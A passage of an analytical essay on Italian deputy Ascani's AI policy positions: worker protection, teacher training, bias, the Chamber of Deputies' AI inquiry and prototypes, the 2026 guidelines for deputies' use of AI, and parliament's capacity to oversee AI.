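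That last charge was too strong, as was her party's claim that the bill contained no protection for workers. The bill provided for AI to be used to improve working conditions and protect workers' physical and mental health. It required employers to tell workers when they use AI. It also set up an observatory at the labour ministry to monitor AI's effects on work and promote training, but it gave workers no new income support. Barabotti pointed to the training and monitoring provisions and argued that AI would create new professions as well as change old ones. He agreed that without massive investment in training, AI could produce new inequality.

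Evidence from early 2026 suggests that AI had caused only small job losses by then. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These forecasts are uncertain and predate the stronger AI systems released later in 2026, so the eventual job losses could be much larger.

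Even the modest forecast would be expensive to deal with. Italy has about 24 million people in work, so a 0.7% cut would mean roughly 170,000 fewer jobs. Paying that many people €1,000 a month for a year would cost about €2 billion, before any training. This is only a rough illustration, since the survey did not cover Italy and some firms would cut jobs by not replacing people who leave.

Young people may need help that her wording does not cover. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, many of those affected will have no tasks to lose because they were never hired. Italy's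 main unemployment benefit would not help them either, because it requires at least 13 weeks of contributions in the previous four years.

Ascani has not said whether her protection would cover them, or freelance illustrators and translators, who are among the creative workers she worries about. She also has not said whether workers would have to prove that they lost work because of AI, which is hard when a company reorganises for several reasons. She could avoid that problem by improving support for everyone who loses work, but this would cost more. She has not proposed a way to fund either approach, such as general taxation or a levy on companies that use AI.

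### Teachers, access, bias and women

She has asked for investment most consistently in education. In Brussels she said that protecting young people was "only half the task" and that the other half fell to schools, which needed investment above all in teachers. In June 2025 she had attacked the majority for rejecting an amendment to train teachers in the use of AI. She said that without that investment Italy had already lost the challenge.

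She supports equal access by citing a saying of Lorenzo Milani, a priest and educator who taught poor children in rural Tuscany, that someone who knows a hundred words will always serve a master who knows a thousand. But equal access alone would not resolve her complaint about power. Giving every Italian pupil a free account with an American chatbot would make access more equal, but it would also make Italy more dependent on the company that supplied it.

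In a committee debate on 28 May 2025, she argued that AI systems absorb false stories and hatred of minorities from the internet and can make existing discrimination worse. She supported an amendment to define "AI bias" in the bill. According to the Camera dei deputati minutes, she suggested "hallucinations" as an Italian alternative to the English word "bias". This was a mistake, because bias is a systematic slant that, unlike a hallucination, can appear even when every statement is true.

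Alessio Butti, the government's undersecretary for innovation, replied that the AI Act did not define bias and that scientists had found a single definition practically impossible. He agreed that data quality needed attention. The committees rejected the amendment. The lack of an agreed definition did not prevent the government from proposing another way to reduce discrimination.

Ascani also raised pluralism in the same debate, saying that because generative AI works from statistics, it tends to return the views of the majority and leave out others. She thought this was especially serious for journalism, where some publishers had signed what she called hasty agreements to use AI software, with bad effects on their staff.

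Of her remarks in Brussels, those on women are reported in the least detail. Radiocor reports only that she stressed equal access to technology, the fight against deepfakes, and prejudice in the sources that AI draws on. Deepfakes are the only one of these issues on which she has made a detailed proposal aimed largely at protecting women. Her bill of May 2026 would require sexual deepfakes to be removed within two hours.

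## Why does she want parliaments to build their own knowledge of AI, and what has the Chamber built?

Ascani wants parliaments to understand AI because it is changing how deputies get information and deal with the public, and because a deputy who trusts it blindly can damage confidence in the institution. With her as chair, the Supervisory Committee has held an inquiry, selected three projects for AI tools and adopted guidelines for deputies. This work mostly helps the Chamber use AI well. It does little to help deputies oversee the companies that make AI or the ministries that deploy it, which would require independent specialists and the power to obtain documents.

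### The argument

In its 2024 report, the committee argues that parliament should lead the change that generative AI brings, using shared criteria adopted after study, rather than treat it as a burden imposed from outside.

Ascani gave a more practical reason in her interview with Il Sole 24 Ore on 30 July 2026. She said the main risk was to the public's trust, and described a deputy who cites a court ruling that an AI system has invented, and another who overlooks a recent law because the system left it out. She said AI should not be treated as "an oracle". She cited no real case from the Italian parliament and no evidence of how much such a mistake would affect trust, but these mistakes are common enough elsewhere to make the worry reasonable.

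Her argument applies both to using AI and to overseeing it, which take different skills. A deputy who can spot a ruling invented by AI may not know how to check whether a ministry's fraud-detection software treats foreigners unfairly. Gianluca Misuraca, a specialist in digital government, made a similar distinction at the committee's hearings in May 2023. According to the Chamber of Deputies report, he separated "governing AI", or setting rules for it, from "governing with AI", or using it without giving up control of decisions.

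### Who informed the committee?

The hearings ran from 18 April 2023 to 9 January 2024. The report lists 14 speakers. Seven came from universities and research institutes, and seven came from companies (two each from Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, and one from OpenAI). The delegation that went to Seattle and San Francisco in October 2023 met executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce, OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Stanford researchers.

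The committee was right to hear the companies, which knew their products best. But the companies also had an interest in selling those products and in influencing the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. Anna Makanju of OpenAI suggested that parliament could use its model to search existing legislation and draft bills. She also said that OpenAI supported regulation and that the draft Act was going in the right direction. Eight days earlier, *TIME* magazine had reported, based on European Commission documents, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of that draft. The published summary of her hearing does not mention this lobbying, and the summaries do not record the deputies' questions.

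Microsoft's Mattia De Rosa also made a technical claim that needed checking. He said the way to stop AI from inventing information was to give it a large collection of documents and make it reason only from them. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested commercial legal research tools that draw on such collections and found that they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Newer systems probably do better, but the study shows why a parliament needs advice from people who test these products and do not sell them.

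The academics provided some of that independence. Paolo Benanti, the theologian who later spoke alongside Ascani in Brussels, warned that AI finds correlations, which can mislead people who mistake them for causes. Nestor Maslej of Stanford reported that industry had produced 32 major machine-learning models in 2022 and universities only three. The philosopher Maurizio Ferraris wanted parliament to help bring experts together so that users would not face the power of AI alone.

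The 14 speakers include nobody from Italy's data protection authority, which is the most surprising absence. Less than three weeks before the first hearing, the authority had blocked ChatGPT in Italy over OpenAI's handling of personal data.

### An AI summary of the experts' views

The committee also used AI to prepare the report's overview of where the experts agreed and differed. It used three models from OpenAI and one from Meta, so products of two companies that had given evidence helped to sum it up. The committee named the models in a footnote, but the result is poor.

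The overview lists 17 points on which "the experts agreed". One is that customers' data are not used for training and are kept only briefly, but the summaries of the hearings attribute this to Makanju, who was describing OpenAI's service. The models presented a company's assurance about its product as expert consensus. Another supposed point of agreement, that AI needs "machine ethics", comes from one philosopher, Gianfranco Basti.

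The list of 15 disagreements has the opposite fault. It contrasts experts who say larger models perform better with others who say rising costs have pushed universities out of the field. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic made both remarks, and they do not conflict. Anyone could have caught these errors by comparing the overview with the summaries a few pages earlier, and Ascani now asks deputies to make this kind of check.

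### From three stages to three prototypes

The report proposed introducing generative AI in three stages after testing, first to the Chamber's offices, then to individual deputies, then to the public. The committee then issued an open call, the Camera dei deputati's *Manifestazione d’interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l’utilizzo dell’intelligenza artificiale generativa*, whose criteria included reliability and limiting hallucinations. The committee chose three of the 28 proposals it received. As Taglialatela describes them in *Le assemblee rappresentative nell’era dell’intelligenza artificiale*, the resulting prototypes closely match the three stages.

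| Stage in the 2024 report | Prototype | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation by the Chamber's offices | Norma | Helps with complex documents |
| Work of individual deputies | Drafting tools | Help to write texts and amendments |
| Information for the public | DepuChat | Helps citizens to hold deputies to account |

Taglialatela says all three rely on certified data and human oversight. A forum post, *Intelligenza artificiale nel parlamento italiano*, lists GenAI4Lex and Legislab, a project from the Politecnico di Milano and the Istituto Einaudi, among the winners. If that is right, the call brought in researchers who could build and test systems for the Chamber, which the hearings alone could not do.

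Taglialatela describes the tools as still on trial, and it is unclear how accurate they are or whether any had entered regular use by December 2026. In the report, the lawyer Ernesto Belisario writes that parliaments should adopt generative AI only after tests show that it meets the committee's principles. He gives an accuracy of 90% for a tool that the US House of Representatives uses to compare bills with existing law. A similar figure for Norma would help deputies judge how far to trust it.

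The Chamber has used AI to classify parliamentary documents since the 1990s, and more recently to transcribe debates, subtitle broadcasts and sort amendments. Its staff therefore have long experience checking the output of these systems.

The report ends with eight principles for AI in parliament:

- transparency
- reliable information
- human accountability
- training
- public participation
- security
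- public benefit
- protection from interference

The first principle comes closest to oversight, because it would give parliament all the information and rights it needs to explain how its AI systems work. Lorenzo Fontana, the Chamber's president, similarly said at the report's launch that AI must be open and comprehensible, according to ANSA's *IA sia strumento per servire l’umanità e non viceversa* (2024). But OpenAI has never disclosed what data it used to train GPT-4, one of the models behind the overview, so the committee's own report would not have met the principle, read strictly. The principle also covers only the systems that parliament uses.

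### The 2026 guidelines

The draft that reached the committee on 30 July 2026 was 33 pages long and set out four rules. Deputies should keep human control, protect confidential information, check sources and disclose significant use of AI in external material. The committee planned to adopt the draft in September but did so only around 2 December, after it had grown to 56 pages. Briotti reports that universities and scientific experts helped develop it.

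The final text adds a fifth rule, to choose suitable tools, according to Zazoom's *IA e Parlamento istruzioni per l'uso* (2026), a summary of an article in the magazine *Formiche*. The text also contains 18 questions for deputies to ask themselves before, during and after using AI. It recommends an ordinary search engine for photographs and well-known facts, partly to save the water and energy that data centres use. In July, Ascani had described the limit on using AI more broadly, saying that deputies must know when to step back because the risks are high.

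Her example of the invented ruling shows how the rules work together. Suppose a deputy preparing a question to the justice minister about prison overcrowding asks a chatbot for supporting case law. The chatbot supplies a Constitutional Court judgment, with a number, a date and a persuasive quotation, that the court never issued.

1. **Suitable tools:** the deputy should have begun with the court's own online database.
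2. **Confidentiality:** the deputy must not paste the unfiled question into a public chatbot, whose owner might store it abroad or train a model on it.
3. **Checking sources:** the deputy looks up the judgment on the court's website, does not find it and removes the citation.
4. **Disclosure:** if AI contributed significantly to the published question, the deputy says so. This would not excuse a false citation.
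5. **Human control:** the deputy answers for the final text, even if an assistant wrote it.

The third step catches the error in a minute or two. Ascani's other example, the missing law, is harder to catch because there is no false citation to look up. The guidelines also warn of summaries in which every fact is correct but awkward positions are left out. To notice an omission, the deputy must already know the subject or ask someone who does, such as the Chamber's research staff. This is the best argument for Ascani's view that parliament needs its own knowledge, and it supports keeping human specialists as well as training deputies to use chatbots.

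The confidentiality rule also makes the Chamber's own tools more valuable. The draft's warning applied to public AI tools and, apparently, to any others the administration had not supplied (the English translation is garbled here). If the drafting tools come into use, deputies could use them to work safely on unfiled bills.

### Do the guidelines bind anyone?

They appear to be advice. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Human oversight and content creators always remaining responsible for content*, the draft described its contents as recommendations that offered general criteria and did not replace the Chamber's security and data-protection rules. It also protected deputies' freedom to carry out their mandate as they see fit. Zazoom's *Il vademecum per i deputati su come usare l'Ai* (2026), summarising an article from the news site Open, reports that deputies are "advised" not to share political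 strategies or confidential negotiations with public chatbots. None of the press reports mentions a penalty.

Lawyers face stricter treatment than deputies. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Article 68 of the Italian constitution protects deputies from legal action over opinions they express in their parliamentary work, so a deputy who made the same mistake would mainly risk embarrassment. That risk may deter some deputies, since opponents and journalists have reason to check what they say. But Briotti reports that the Chamber published the guidelines on its internal portal, and voters will find it harder to hold a deputy to them if they stay there.

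Other laws make some of the guidelines' duties binding. The AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes and of some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for, so a deputy who checks an AI-written article before publishing it usually has no legal duty to disclose that AI wrote it. The guidelines ask for more openness. *AI Act and National Parliaments* (Bresciani and Palmirani, 2025) concludes that the Act applies to parliaments but demands relatively little of them, so each parliament must take the risks seriously itself. This supports Ascani's decision to write rules for the Chamber, but it also makes the lack of enforcement matter more.

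### Does AI give experts power at the expense of politics?

Italian legal scholars disagree about how far AI changes parliament. One worry is epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If deputies depend on technical analysis they cannot challenge, the people who produce it gain power without being elected.

In *L'intelligenza artificiale in Parlamento*, Bresciani (2025) argues that AI need not make this worse. He considers its use constitutionally neutral as long as anyone can publicly dispute what it produces. He points out that human experts can also be biased and hard to follow, and says AI might make technical debates more democratic by giving more people access to specialist knowledge. For example, a small party with few researchers could use it to question the government's budget forecasts.

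His condition is hard to meet, however, because deputies can properly dispute a chatbot's output only if they can see the sources behind it and have time to read them. A committee can summon a human expert and ask how they reached a figure, but a chatbot's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

Verrigno (2026) is more worried. In *Quando il Parlamento incontra la “tecnica”*, he argues that using AI in the amendment stage, as the Italian parliament already does, radically changes the amendment itself, the institution and some basic constitutional principles. The way AI orders and groups amendments can affect which ones get a separate vote. The danger depends on whether officials check the result and deputies can contest it.

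*Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process* distinguishes between AI that assists legislators, AI that enhances human abilities and AI that takes decisions. The paper considers assistance acceptable with safeguards, but argues that the other two uses tend to conflict with basic constitutional principles. Ascani's "augmented intelligence" is closer to assistance than to enhancement, despite the name, because she describes it as a support for people who keep their own judgement.

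Taglialatela adds that parliamentary decisions must remain collective as well as human. Ascani's five rules mostly concern the individual user. If most of the 400 deputies ask the same few chatbots about a bill, each may check the answer carefully and still begin from the same framing of the issue, even if they all follow the rules. Ascani raised a similar concern about pluralism in 2025, but the rules do not address it directly.

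### How much of this is oversight?

The Chamber's work helps oversight to some extent, because officials who have tested prototypes know where such systems fail and can help deputies ask better questions. In the report, the first stage of adoption was also meant to help with scrutiny of government policy, so a good research tool could make it easier to check what ministers do in any field.

The German Bundestag has a more permanent arrangement. Scientists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), which dates from 1990, and a parliamentary committee commissions the studies. TAB published one on ChatGPT in April 2023, the month of the Chamber's first hearing. TAB's researchers do not sell AI and can return to the subject as it changes, whereas the Chamber's inquiry ended in January 2024. Italian scientists and science writers have campaigned since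 2019 for a permanent source of scientific advice in their own parliament.

But TAB cannot force a company or ministry to hand over documents. The Dutch parliament needed stronger powers to investigate the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. In 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. Article 82 of the Italian constitution similarly lets either house set up a committee of inquiry with the powers of a court. The Supervisory Committee's inquiry, however, was only a fact-finding exercise, and the companies took part voluntarily.

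At the hearings, Sellitto of Anthropic said that governments needed to invest ambitiously in their ability to monitor and evaluate AI. This was the clearest call there for public oversight capacity and, surprisingly, it came from a company. In its principles, the committee asks for training and up-to-date expertise but does not propose a body to carry out such evaluations.

Ascani does not propose one in her 2024 introduction or her July 2026 interview either. In a statement to Radiocor that August, she said that the guidelines and an accompanying information platform should spread "a culture of responsible use". The committee promised to update the platform regularly, which would help deputies keep up with new tools. When she has asked for control over AI companies, as in her June 2025 speech, she has wanted it to come from regulation and from authorities independent of the government. Such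 authorities could do much of the technical work, but without its own specialists the Chamber would struggle to judge whether they were doing it well.
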